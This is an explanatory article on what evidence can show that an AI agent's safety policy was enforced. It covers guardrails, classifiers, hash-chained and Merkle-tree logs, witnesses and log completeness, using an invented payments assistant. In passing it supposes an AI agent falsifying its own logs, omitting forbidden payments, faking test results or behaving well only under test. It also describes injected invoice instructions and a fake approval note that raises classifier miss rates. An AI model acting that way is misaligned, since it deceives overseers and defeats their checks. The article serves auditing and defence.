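# What counts as admissible evidence that an AI system's safety policy was actually enforced

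## What "enforced" means and what the evidence has to show

Companies now run AI systems that send email, move money, edit files and call other firms' software, as well as answer questions. The company running such a system, called its operator, often promises that the system obeys a safety policy, meaning a stated rule about what it may do. A policy may cap payments or prohibit a kind of answer. Enforcement is the check that applies the policy to a particular request or action and can stop it, and the software that performs this check is a guardrail. When money is misdirected or a customer is harmed, courts, regulators and customers want to know whether the check worked. Nearly all the evidence is digital (logs, configuration files, signed reports, test results), and the operator usually made and kept most of it.

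The example from here on is an invented company whose AI assistant pays suppliers and answers customers' questions under two policies. Rule A is an exact rule that forbids payments above 10,000 euros without recorded human approval. Rule B requires the assistant to refuse to give dangerous advice, which is a matter of judgement. A few lines of ordinary code apply Rule A. For Rule B, the company uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to check each draft answer and block those it rates dangerous. On 3 June the assistant pays 14,000 euros to a supplier that does not exist. The same day, it advises a customer to mix two cleaning products, which produces a toxic gas. The company claims that it enforced both rules.

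### Five claims in one sentence

"We enforced the rule" can mean any of five things, each of which calls for different evidence: that the policy existed, that the company had installed the code to enforce it, that the code ran on this request, that it decided correctly, or that nothing bypassed it.

| Claim | Evidence for the 14,000-euro payment | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy existed | A dated, numbered version of Rule A from before 3 June | The rule was only a document, or a line in the assistant's instructions |
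| The company had installed the enforcing code | Installation records and a fingerprint of the program on the payment server | Someone had switched the program off, or set it to watch and not block |
| The code ran on this request | An entry that the check itself wrote for this payment | The check misread the amount or accepted a worthless approval |
| It decided correctly | The amount, the approval and the time of each, so that an outsider can apply the rule again | Other payments never reached the check |
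| Nothing went round it | The bank's own list of payments, with a matching entry from the check for every one | The company also pays from an account at another bank |

A company that offers its assistant's instructions as proof that it enforced Rule A has shown only that the policy existed. As *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) puts it, "Specification is not enforcement". In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (systems that use software tools) on tasks involving airline bookings, in-car controls and medical records. They wrote the rules into each agent's instructions but put nothing in place to stop violations. In 20% to 78% of tasks, the agent broke at least one rule that ordinary code could have enforced. The 78% figure comes from tasks meant to provoke violations, and newer models have since overtaken the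 two tested, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

An installed policy check may only monitor actions, without blocking any. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation, where the check is present and evaluates the policy, from enforcement, where it blocks or changes the action. A check that only monitors and one that can block may write identical "allowed" entries for a properly approved payment. The simplest way to tell them apart is to try to send 10,001 euros without approval and see whether the payment fails, though a test in May is indirect evidence about a payment in June.

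A guardrail can also run and still make the wrong decision. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that gives users an attestation, a signed hardware report that a named guardrail ran before a reply was sent. In their experiments, the content-safety guardrail caught 54% of the unsafe material. The attestation would be just as genuine for the 46% the guardrail missed, and they warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

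The hardest claim to prove is that nothing bypassed the check. Security engineers call the ideal check a reference monitor. The US government control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* calls for one that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test. A log from the check cannot show that it was always invoked, because a payment that never reached the check leaves no entry. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for authorising high-risk AI actions, therefore treats the absence of other paths as an assumption about the deployment. In the example, that assumption holds only if the assistant has no bank password of its own, and somebody has to inspect the system to confirm this.

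The claim that every action met a policy takes less evidence to disprove than to support. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that one authenticated exception disproves it, provided the record that should hold the missing approval is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence covering every action, and if a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues also want four things settled before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, "A person approves every large payment" is too vague to check, so a checkable version would be "Every payment above 10,000 euros from the main account in June met version 3 of Rule A, judged on the bank's list and the approval system's log".

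### Exact rules and judged rules

Rule A compares a number with a limit and checks for an approval, so anyone with the payment order and the approval record can apply it again and should get the same answer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works with a similar email-and-payments assistant and proves a general result about checks that act before an irreversible step. If such a check can establish every relevant fact without error, it can block all violations and no compliant actions if and only if each violation becomes definite at some particular action and the check's memory can track what it needs. A daily cap per recipient meets both conditions, but "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because nobody knows when the payment goes out whether the confirmation will come.

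Exact rules can still be badly worded. Two payments of 7,000 euros to the same supplier satisfy Rule A. "Recorded human approval" also needs a careful definition. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, an email agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no confirmation for that recipient and attachment, so the email violated the firm's policy. An "OK" in the assistant's own window would be equally poor evidence for Rule A. A better record comes from a system the assistant cannot write to, and names the payee, the amount and the time. Even that record may not settle whether the approval was valid. Janssen (2026) observes in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log of an authority's use does not show that the authority was in force at that instant. The finance manager may have lost signing power the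 day before. None of these records shows what the manager understood when approving.

Rule B can't be checked by recalculation in the same way, because "dangerous" calls for judgement and two careful readers may disagree. The classifier gives each draft a score and blocks those above a threshold. Its errors are either misses (dangerous answers it lets through) or false alarms (harmless answers it blocks). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

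"We enforced Rule B" therefore has two readings. The narrow reading is that every answer went through the classifier and no blocked answer reached a customer. An auditor can check this case by case, much as with Rule A. The broad reading is that no dangerous advice reached a customer. The company's general evidence for this is a miss rate, measured on a sample that people have labelled. If the miss rate is β, the assistant drafts n dangerous answers, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches a customer is 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 such drafts, that chance is 64%.

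Lowering the miss rate can mean blocking many harmless instructions. Ray scored 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attackers' goals, and set thresholds by a statistical method that guarantees a maximum average miss rate. With a 5% limit, every classifier had to block everything. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, one of the stronger classifiers, missed about 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. These results are partly due to the small sample. The method used half of the 35 attackers' goals, about 17, and it needs at least 19 to guarantee a 5% limit. A company with thousands of labelled examples could do much better. But a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is still weak evidence about people who are trying to get past the check. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's prior approval, the miss rates of 8 of 11 classifiers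 rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues classified 93 of 126 requirements (74%) as enforceable by ordinary code, like Rule A, most of them with very simple checks. The share is only a rough guide to typical policies, partly because a language model wrote one of the three policies they studied. They also show how to turn a rule that requires judgment into an exact one. For example, "Do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" can become "block compensation until the customer types the word". The company can prove it enforced the second rule, but that rule would also block compensation for a customer who asks for "my money back", which the first rule allows.

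### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

Courts treat admissibility and weight as separate questions. Admissibility is whether the court will consider an item at all, and weight is how much an admitted item persuades the judge or jury. The UNC School of Government's *701.4 Preliminary Questions [Rule 104]* quotes a 1966 North Carolina ruling that gives admissibility to the judge alone, and credibility and weight to the jury alone. Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), an item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. Relevance is a low bar, but it is not the only requirement for admission. The payment log could meet every requirement and still persuade nobody, because the company wrote it and could have rewritten it.

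The same rules let a party use an organisation's routine practice to prove what it did on a particular occasion. If the check ran on every payment for a year, that is some evidence that it ran on 3 June, even if the entry for that day is missing.

The burden of proof determines who must persuade the court, and how thoroughly. In an American civil case, the party with the burden must usually show that its claim is "more probably true than not true", according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.6 Burden of Proof*. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the customer who mixed the cleaning products sued, the customer would normally have to prove the claim. But if the law makes enforcement of Rule B a defence, the company would have to prove that it enforced the rule. If the records are too thin to favour either side, the party with the burden loses. Miss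 rates are hard to apply in such a case because they describe thousands of answers, while the dispute concerns a single answer that the court can read for itself.

### What makes a record worth believing

A record is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is, such as the payment check's log for June and not a list that someone typed up in July. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since its creation, so that the entry for 3 June still reads 14,000 euros. It is complete if it contains every event it is supposed to cover, here all of June's payments above 10,000 euros. Reliability is a property of the process that produced the record. A reliable payment check, for example, reads "14.000" on a German invoice as fourteen thousand, not fourteen.

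The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* counts completeness as part of integrity. For AI logs, treating them separately is better, because the techniques that detect altered entries don't detect entries that were never written.

Most of those techniques rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters, that a standard function computes from data. For example, the text "Pay 14,000 euros to Norden Supplies" might produce 9b41…c7 (an invented value). The same text always produces the same string, but changing 14,000 to 4,000 produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly devise another text that produces 9b41…c7. An auditor who recorded the hash on 3 June can therefore detect any later edit to the payment order by hashing it again, without having kept a copy. If the auditor first receives both the order and the hash from the company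 in July, the hash can't reveal earlier edits, because whoever edited the order could also have computed a new hash.

A digital signature links the fingerprint to the person or machine that holds a secret key. The signer publishes a matching public key. Software uses the data and the secret key to compute a code that anyone can verify with the public key, but that nobody can feasibly produce without the secret one. If the finance manager signs the order for 14,000 euros and someone changes the amount to 40,000, the signature will no longer verify. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key approved those exact data, but not that this was the manager or that Norden Supplies exists.

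### Who might mislead

Records can go wrong by accident, for example when a server loses a day's log during a move to new storage. Three parties might also make them misleading on purpose.

The operator is in the strongest position to falsify evidence, since it owns the machines, keeps the logs and often holds the signing keys. Jin and colleagues designed their system against a developer who advertises one guardrail and then skips it or runs an altered version. They concede that a developer can also run the real guardrail and craft replies that slip past it. An outside intruder might delete the traces of a theft, or hide text in an invoice that an assistant then treats as an instruction to pay. The AI system itself could also falsify evidence, because many agents write their own logs and record their own approvals. An assistant that made a forbidden payment could leave it out of the log or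 describe it as something else. A deceptive system might also behave well only when it recognises a test.

A safeguard against one of these parties may not work against another. Signing logs with the company's key prevents an intruder who lacks the key from signing a false log, but the company can still sign one. If the assistant cannot write to the approval system, it cannot forge the manager's approval, although the company's administrators may still be able to. None of the three can alter the bank's list of payments without breaking into the bank, but the list does not show whether anyone approved the payments.

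## Tamper-evident logs: how they expose altered records

Suppose that on 3 June the payment check logged "Norden Supplies, 14,000 euros, allowed, no approval on file". If the log is an ordinary text file, an administrator can change the amount to 9,400 in July, and the file will look as though it had always read 9,400. A tamper-evident log ties the entries together so that this change, though still possible, conflicts with another value. The log's strength as evidence depends largely on who holds that value.

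### Chaining the entries

The simplest such log is a hash chain. Beside each entry, the logging program stores a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, entryᵢ is the i-th entry, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and on every earlier one. The log for 3 June might hold three entries, shown here with short invented hashes:

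| i | Entry | Hash stored on 3 June | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, Baltic Paper, 2,300 euros, allowed | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2 | 11:02, Norden Supplies, 14,000 euros, allowed (edited to 9,400) | a07b | e394 |
| 3 | 15:40, Ost Freight, 610 euros, allowed | 2f68 | 71d0 |

If the administrator edits only the amount, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets e394, but the log has a07b. The administrator can replace a07b with e394, but then the third hash no longer matches, because H(e394, entry 3) is 71d0 and the log has 2f68. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with the third also causes a hash mismatch.

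The administrator can also replace 2f68, which makes the whole log consistent again. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the entire log can recompute every hash after the edit. A computer does this for thousands of entries in well under a second. As with the hash of a single payment order, the edit can then be detected only by comparison with an earlier copy that someone else holds, in this case a copy of 2f68.

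The final hash alone is enough to fix the contents of the whole history. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that nobody can produce two different histories with the same final hash without breaking the hash function. For histories of equal length, the argument works backwards from the end. If the final hashes match, either the inputs to the last step also match or two different inputs have produced the same hash, which should be infeasible. If the inputs match, so do the last entries and the hashes before them, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Because the histories differ somewhere, repeating this must eventually reveal two different inputs with the same hash.

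The idea comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), which linked documents in this way so that even the time-stamping service could not backdate one. Designs for AI agents use it almost unchanged. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that blocks any action outside a signed authorisation. The authorisation can cap total payments or require a person to confirm each one. The gateway adds a record of every decision to a chain, including the version of the authorisation it applied and the result of checking each condition. Mandato is still under construction, and the paper includes a plan for measurements but no results.

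### Signing the log and erasing the keys

Signing the latest hash stops only an intruder who lacks the key, and one who takes over the logging program's machine will find the key there, because the program needs it in order to sign. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offered a cheap way round this, in which the machine keeps changing its key and destroying the old one. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the procedure:

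1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A₀.
2. For each entry j, the logging machine computes the chain hash and uses the current key Aⱼ to make an authentication code for it, which only someone with that key can produce or check.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ for good.

Hash functions run only one way. An intruder who takes over the machine on 4 June finds the current key and can compute all later ones, but can't work back to the key for 3 June and so can't write a valid replacement for the Norden entry. The intruder can delete the entry, but the trusted machine can derive every key from A₀ and will notice the loss the next time it receives the log. Cryptographers call this property forward security, or forward integrity for logs.

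Schneier and Kelsey are blunt about the limits. After the takeover, the machine logs whatever the intruder wants, and no security measure can prevent that. Nor can cryptography prevent deletion, which takes write-once storage or a paper printout. (They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.)

The scheme is much weaker against the operator. It assumes that the logging machine can be trusted until somebody breaks in, but a company that plans ahead can copy A₀ on the first day and recreate every key later. The authentication codes are also a problem in court, because anyone who can check them can forge them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that the public can't verify logs built on these shared secrets, and that logs built on public-key signatures take more computation to write and check.

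### Merkle trees: proving one entry without showing the rest

To show that the Norden entry belongs to a hash chain that ended the year with a particular hash, the company must supply data for every later entry. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* proposed a form of Merkle tree as an alternative. For a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain and about 3 kilobytes with the tree.

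A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, hashes entries in pairs. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time, then hashes those results two at a time, until a single hash remains, called the root. If the payment log has grown to seven entries by 4 June, the tree looks like this, where "3–4" stands for the hash that covers entries 3 and 4:

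```
                root (1–7)
              /            \
          1–4                5–7
         /    \             /    \
      1–2      3–4       5–6      7
     /   \    /   \     /   \
    1     2  3     4   5     6
```

To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the company hands over the entry and three hashes: 1, 3–4 and 5–7. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with 1 to get 1–2, combines that with 3–4 to get 1–4, and combines that with 5–7. If the result matches the root the company signed, the entry is in the log. This kind of proof, called an inclusion proof, needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The proof therefore grows with the base-2 logarithm of the log's length, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains. A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes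 at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. On the evening of 3 June the log had three entries, and its root was computed from hash 1–2, which covers the first two entries, and hash 3, which covers the third. To link that root to the new one, the company supplies hashes 3, 4, 1–2 and 5–7. The auditor computes the old root from 1–2 and 3, then the new root from all four. Because both calculations use 1–2 and 3, the first three entries must be the same in both logs. If the company had edited the Norden entry overnight, no value for 1–2 would produce both roots.

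*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines these proofs. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and it brought Merkle-tree logs into everyday use. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the number of levels, so at most 21 for a million entries. Before hashing, the standard also adds one byte to the front of each entry and a different byte to the front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

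The company can prove one payment this way without revealing its other suppliers. But a hash hides an entry only if outsiders can't guess the entry. If the company hashed only the words "approved" or "not approved", anyone could hash both and see which one matched. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason. The company can prevent this guessing by adding a long random value to each payment entry before hashing it.

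### Time-stamps and witnesses

All these checks need an earlier hash or root that the company cannot change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run within the operator's own systems still requires everyone to trust the operator. If no auditor was watching on 3 June, the company needs another outsider to have recorded the log's hash or root that day.

The company can send the current root to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing that root and the time. The authority never sees the payments. If the company holds a token from 18:00 on 3 June and rewrites the log in July, the new root won't match the one in the token. Crosby and Wallach mention an older way to get the same effect, printing the root in a newspaper.

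A time-stamp covers only what the log contained when the company sent the root. With hourly stamps, the company has until noon to alter the 11:02 entry without detection. Racioppi acknowledges this gap in Mandato, where shorter intervals would narrow it but cost more. The company could also get round time-stamps by keeping two logs, one with the Norden payment and one without, getting tokens for both every hour, and deciding in July which to produce. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency proof.

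A log can show different clients different histories, which security engineers call a split view or a fork. Laurie and colleagues concede that this can defeat their auditing, and they conclude that people must treat each log as a trusted third party. A split is hard to maintain, however, because a client who has accepted one branch will require every later root to extend it. The company therefore has to maintain both branches indefinitely and never confuse which clients have seen which. If two clients on different branches compare signed roots, they will expose the split, and the signatures will make it hard for the company to deny.

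Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest root it has countersigned for each log. When the company presents a new root, it must attach a consistency proof from the stored root. The witness checks the proof and, if it is valid, countersigns and stores the new root. It won't countersign the second branch, because no valid proof connects that branch to the stored root. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes witnesses working together so that all users of a log see the same history.

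The protection from witness countersignatures depends on how many the auditor requires. If there are n witnesses and a root needs k of them, any two groups of signers share at least 2k − n members. With four out of five required, at least three witnesses would have to sign both histories for the company to maintain two conflicting logs. This works only if everyone relies on the same list of witnesses. If the auditor trusts one group of witnesses and the injured customer's lawyer trusts another, the company can show each group a different history.

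Public witness services are still new. Transparency.dev lists witnesses run by a Google team at the staging level, one step before full service, with a production witness in preparation. IPng's page *Certificate Transparency* describes a staging witness that an independent operator load-tested to 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs. The operator's production witness is also unfinished. A company need not wait for either, because its auditor or insurer could run a witness. Companies could also witness one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey had machines enter each other's current hashes in their logs, and Maniatis and Baker's *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (2002) extended tamper-evident histories across services that distrust each other.

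A log exposes altered records only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the company knows nobody will ever audit a particular root, it can tamper with the entries beneath it, and the log is then not tamper-evident. Outside checks have caught problems in certificate logs. According to Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, a check in July 2025 found that blocks of data were missing from one of Cloudflare's new logs. A member of Google's Chrome team credited the discovery to Andrew Ayer, and Cloudflare withdrew its request for browsers to accept that family of logs. The cause was not yet known and may have been an innocent fault. Even diligent checking covers only the records that reached the log.

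### Answering before the record is safe

A log can lose an entry without anybody tampering with it. For example, a policy check allows a payment, the payment goes out, and the server loses power before the log entry reaches the disk. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI to address this problem and measured the overhead of solving it.

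When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and moves it to disk a little later. The program can instead force the data to disk and wait for the operating system to report that it has finished. If the check answers "allowed" before then, the payment can go ahead while the only record of the decision is in memory, where a power cut would erase it. The only way to prevent this is to save the record before answering, which makes every request wait for the disk. Background queues and cryptographic proofs don't remove the need for this wait.

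If RuntimeGuard-AI saves the decision before answering, a power failure between the two steps can leave a record of permission for a payment that never went out. For an investigator, this is better than a payment with no record, because the bank's list will show that no money moved. When the assistant retries the identical request, RuntimeGuard-AI returns the original decision without adding a second record. It rejects a request that reuses the same identifier with different content.

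Each answer comes with a signed receipt. The receipt identifies the request and its record, gives the record's place in the sequence, and carries a flag for whether the record had reached the disk. The record includes a hash of the policy text the program applied, which ties the decision to one version of the rule. There are three modes:

- **Buffered:** the program hands the record to the operating system and answers at once, with the flag set to "not durable".
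- **Data sync:** it forces the record's contents to disk before answering, with the flag set to "durable".
- **Full sync:** it also forces the file's housekeeping data, such as its modification time, to disk before giving the "durable" answer.

A receipt is most useful when someone other than the company holds it. If the bank keeps one for each payment, it can later ask the company for the matching record and an inclusion proof. If the company can't produce them, its signature on the receipt is evidence against it. Certificate logs similarly return a signed timestamp for each certificate they accept, and if a log later fails to produce the certificate, that is evidence that it misbehaved.

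Beshane ran the tests on an Apple M4 Pro computer. These figures are for four simultaneous workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, and each is the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests:

| Mode | Median wait | 99% of requests finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.9 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 141.9 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
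| Data sync | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Full sync | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Forcing each record to disk cut the rate from 27,193 requests a second to about 242, a factor of roughly 112. Adding workers didn't increase the rate, because records enter the log one at a time to keep the sequence unbroken. With one, four and eight workers, the rate stayed near 243 while the median wait rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds.

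This slowdown hardly matters for Rule A. At 240 a second the company could log over 20 million payments a day, and nobody would notice a few extra milliseconds on a bank transfer. A chat service that had to log Rule B decisions for thousands of answers a second couldn't run this design on one such machine. Databases commonly force many records to disk in one operation, so each request still waits but the system handles far more requests per second. Beshane measured only one record per operation, so the figure of 242 a second applies to this design and isn't a general limit.

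Building the Merkle tree takes little time by comparison, and the program does it later, separately from handling requests. It groups saved records into a tree, signs the root and links it to the previous signed root. Sealing 100,000 records this way took 97 milliseconds. Checking one inclusion proof took 4 microseconds, and checking the signature took 26 microseconds. After a restart, the program took just under a second to reopen and read back 100,000 records and check that no sequence number was missing. It discards a final record that a crash cut short but rejects damage to any complete record.

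The paper also corrects earlier work by Beshane, who had published a version that wrote its records in the background and used zero-knowledge proofs, and had reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane now treats this as a design failure and has dropped the proof component, a dummy unconnected to the policy decisions. Beshane also set the test plan in advance and fingerprinted the source code and raw results, so that others can tell whether they are testing the same program. This makes the new figures easier to believe, although they still come from one author, one computer and one simple text-matching policy.

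The "durable" flag depends on the disk and operating system, which may report that data are safely stored when they aren't. The receipts also give little protection against a dishonest operator acting alone. Someone with full control of the machine can replace the program, keys and log together, restore an older copy of the log, or sign two conflicting histories. Beshane excludes these attacks from the prototype's guarantees and names external witnesses as the remedy for forked histories.

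### An agent log with an outside anchor

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) focuses on the outside copy that Beshane's prototype lacks. Its recorder describes each action of an AI agent in eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the guardrail's verdict and policy version, the identity of any human approver, and the command that actually ran. The entries form a hash chain, and every hundred of them also form a Merkle tree. The recorder hashes each tree's root together with the value for the previous batch. It writes only the resulting 32 bytes, not the entries themselves, to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and none can rewrite alone.

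The tests altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding Merkle trees caught all ten edits and all ten deletions. Neither method caught forked logs, because each branch is internally consistent, but comparing the branches with the blockchain exposed all ten forks. These results follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the code works.

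Recording an entry took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the blockchain work on a test network and estimated its cost from assumed rates. Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry a second, batches of that size leave the newest entries exposed for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the cheaper network.

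The 48 microseconds can't fairly be compared with Beshane's 142, because the two programs do different work on different machines. They also protect against different problems. A blockchain anchor can't restore an entry that was only in memory when the power failed, and forcing entries to disk doesn't stop the company from rewriting them later. An operator that wants its log to survive crashes and hold up when someone suspects tampering needs to save each entry to disk before answering and anchor the log outside its own systems.

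Anyone checking a log anchored to a public blockchain must still know which blockchain address belongs to the company's recorder, because a company running two recorders under two addresses could anchor two different histories. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that a public blockchain is the only anchor that works between parties who never agreed on an intermediary. They also did not test their design against a time-stamping authority, which they accept may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. The payment company knows its bank, auditor and insurer in advance, so hourly time-stamps and an auditor acting as witness would give it most of the same protection without a blockchain.

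## Missing and misleading entries: what an intact log cannot show

Suppose that on 3 June the assistant paid Norden Supplies through a different program, so the payment check never wrote an entry. The company hash-chains and signs its log, and an auditor countersigns it every hour. Every hash matches, and the only payments listed are 2,300 euros to Baltic Paper and 610 euros to Ost Freight. The log is intact but incomplete, and nothing in it reveals the missing payment.

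### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem has no cryptographic solution. In their model of an audit, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may leave actions out, but doesn't invent any. Independent writers, such as a bank, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never declares a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted. Applied to Rule A, the argument runs as follows:

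1. Take a history in which every payment above 10,000 euros had approval, together with the log it produced.
2. Take a second history that differs only in one extra payment of 14,000 euros, which had no approval and which the assistant left out of the log.
3. The entries are the same in both histories. So are the hashes, signatures and countersignatures, because they all depend only on the entries.
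4. A rule that reads only these records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" wrong for the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

For the same reason, a single exception can refute the claim. If the bank's list shows the 14,000-euro payment and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, every history consistent with both records includes a violation. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have looked different if any violating payment had occurred.

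In one variant of Zhao and colleagues' email case, the authorisation server lost an hour of its approval log during a storage migration. An email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record, but Zhao and colleagues rate it undecidable because the approval may have existed. In another variant, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The mismatch doesn't prove the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the account.

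Courts apply a less strict standard than soundness, so a log that shows no violations can still carry some weight. If a violating payment has a probability q of leaving no entry, finding no violations in the log multiplies the odds of "no violation" against "one violation" by 1/q. For a check that misses one violation in a hundred, that factor is 100. If the company routes every forbidden payment around the check, q is 1 and the log is no evidence either way. Nobody can measure q from the log alone, because it has no record of the violations that were missed.

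### Twenty-eight false records with valid hashes

Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party invents nothing. That is a generous assumption, because a company has little reason to invent violations but might invent checks that never happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, reports an experiment that tested both omissions and inventions. The experiment concerned harnesses, the programs that run AI agents. A harness passes messages to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and usually writes the only record of the run.

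Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for programming tasks, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Separate programs kept a second log outside the harness, at two points the harness couldn't avoid. They recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every process started and file changed on the machine. A script then compared the two logs, marking anything missing from the harness's log as an omission and anything found only there as an invention. This comparison exposed all 28 false records.

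The hash chain was bound to score zero because aider computed it over entries that were already false. The 28 cases therefore illustrate the logical point but are weak evidence of how well an outside log performs in general. A larger test by Dai and colleagues is more informative. They fixed their comparison rules in advance, collected 84 new runs and altered one entry in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it reported no invented entries but reported omissions in 15. These omissions were real, although nobody had tampered with the records. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the SWE-agent harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

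Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. The AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of 115 records with one alteration each, and 5% of the clean originals. Human readers, judged by the majority vote of three people, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. But second logs are rare. Dai and colleagues had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

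An outside log can also contain falsehoods. In a further 14 runs, a modified harness changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the log of model traffic recorded the false results. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it included each test program's exit code. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever controls the outside log is honest, and a dishonest operator would be a harder problem. They did compare 708 logged calls with the model provider's own copies, and all matched. When a company buys its model from another firm, the provider's records could therefore be used to check the company's log. All these runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to payments.

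### One gate for every action

Comparing logs finds omissions afterwards, whereas a gate is meant to prevent them. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, prove that a log is complete if three things hold:

- Only one component has credentials that can make lasting changes.
- Before each change, that component must receive a signed acknowledgement that the log has saved an entry.
- The log's signing key is secure.

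In the example, a payment service would hold the only bank password and wait for the log before sending each transfer. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each task. It also rejected every record where they had injected a bypass or an alteration, though they point out that its design guarantees this.

The proof replaces a very hard question, whether anything bypassed the check, with an easier one, who can move money. The bank can list every user and key with access to the account, and that list is better evidence than the company's word. The guarantee fails if an engineer's old script still has a working password. The company could also break any of the three conditions itself if it runs both the payment service and the log. Rhodes and Kang add that if the rule was badly chosen, the system still causes harm even when the log shows that it obeyed the rule every time.

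### Records kept by the other side

Because the bank's list is independent of the assistant and its operator, an auditor can compare it with the check's log. A bank payment that is missing from the log suggests that the payment bypassed the check. An "allowed" entry with no matching bank payment suggests that the transfer failed or the entry was made up.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes making such records routine. A service that receives an agent's request would sign a receipt containing the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and response. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then post it to a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a receipt without the service's key.

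Figuera acknowledges several gaps in this scheme. An agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts, so the owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. A service could collude with the operator. The public log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would verify. As of the May 2026 draft, no service had adopted the scheme.

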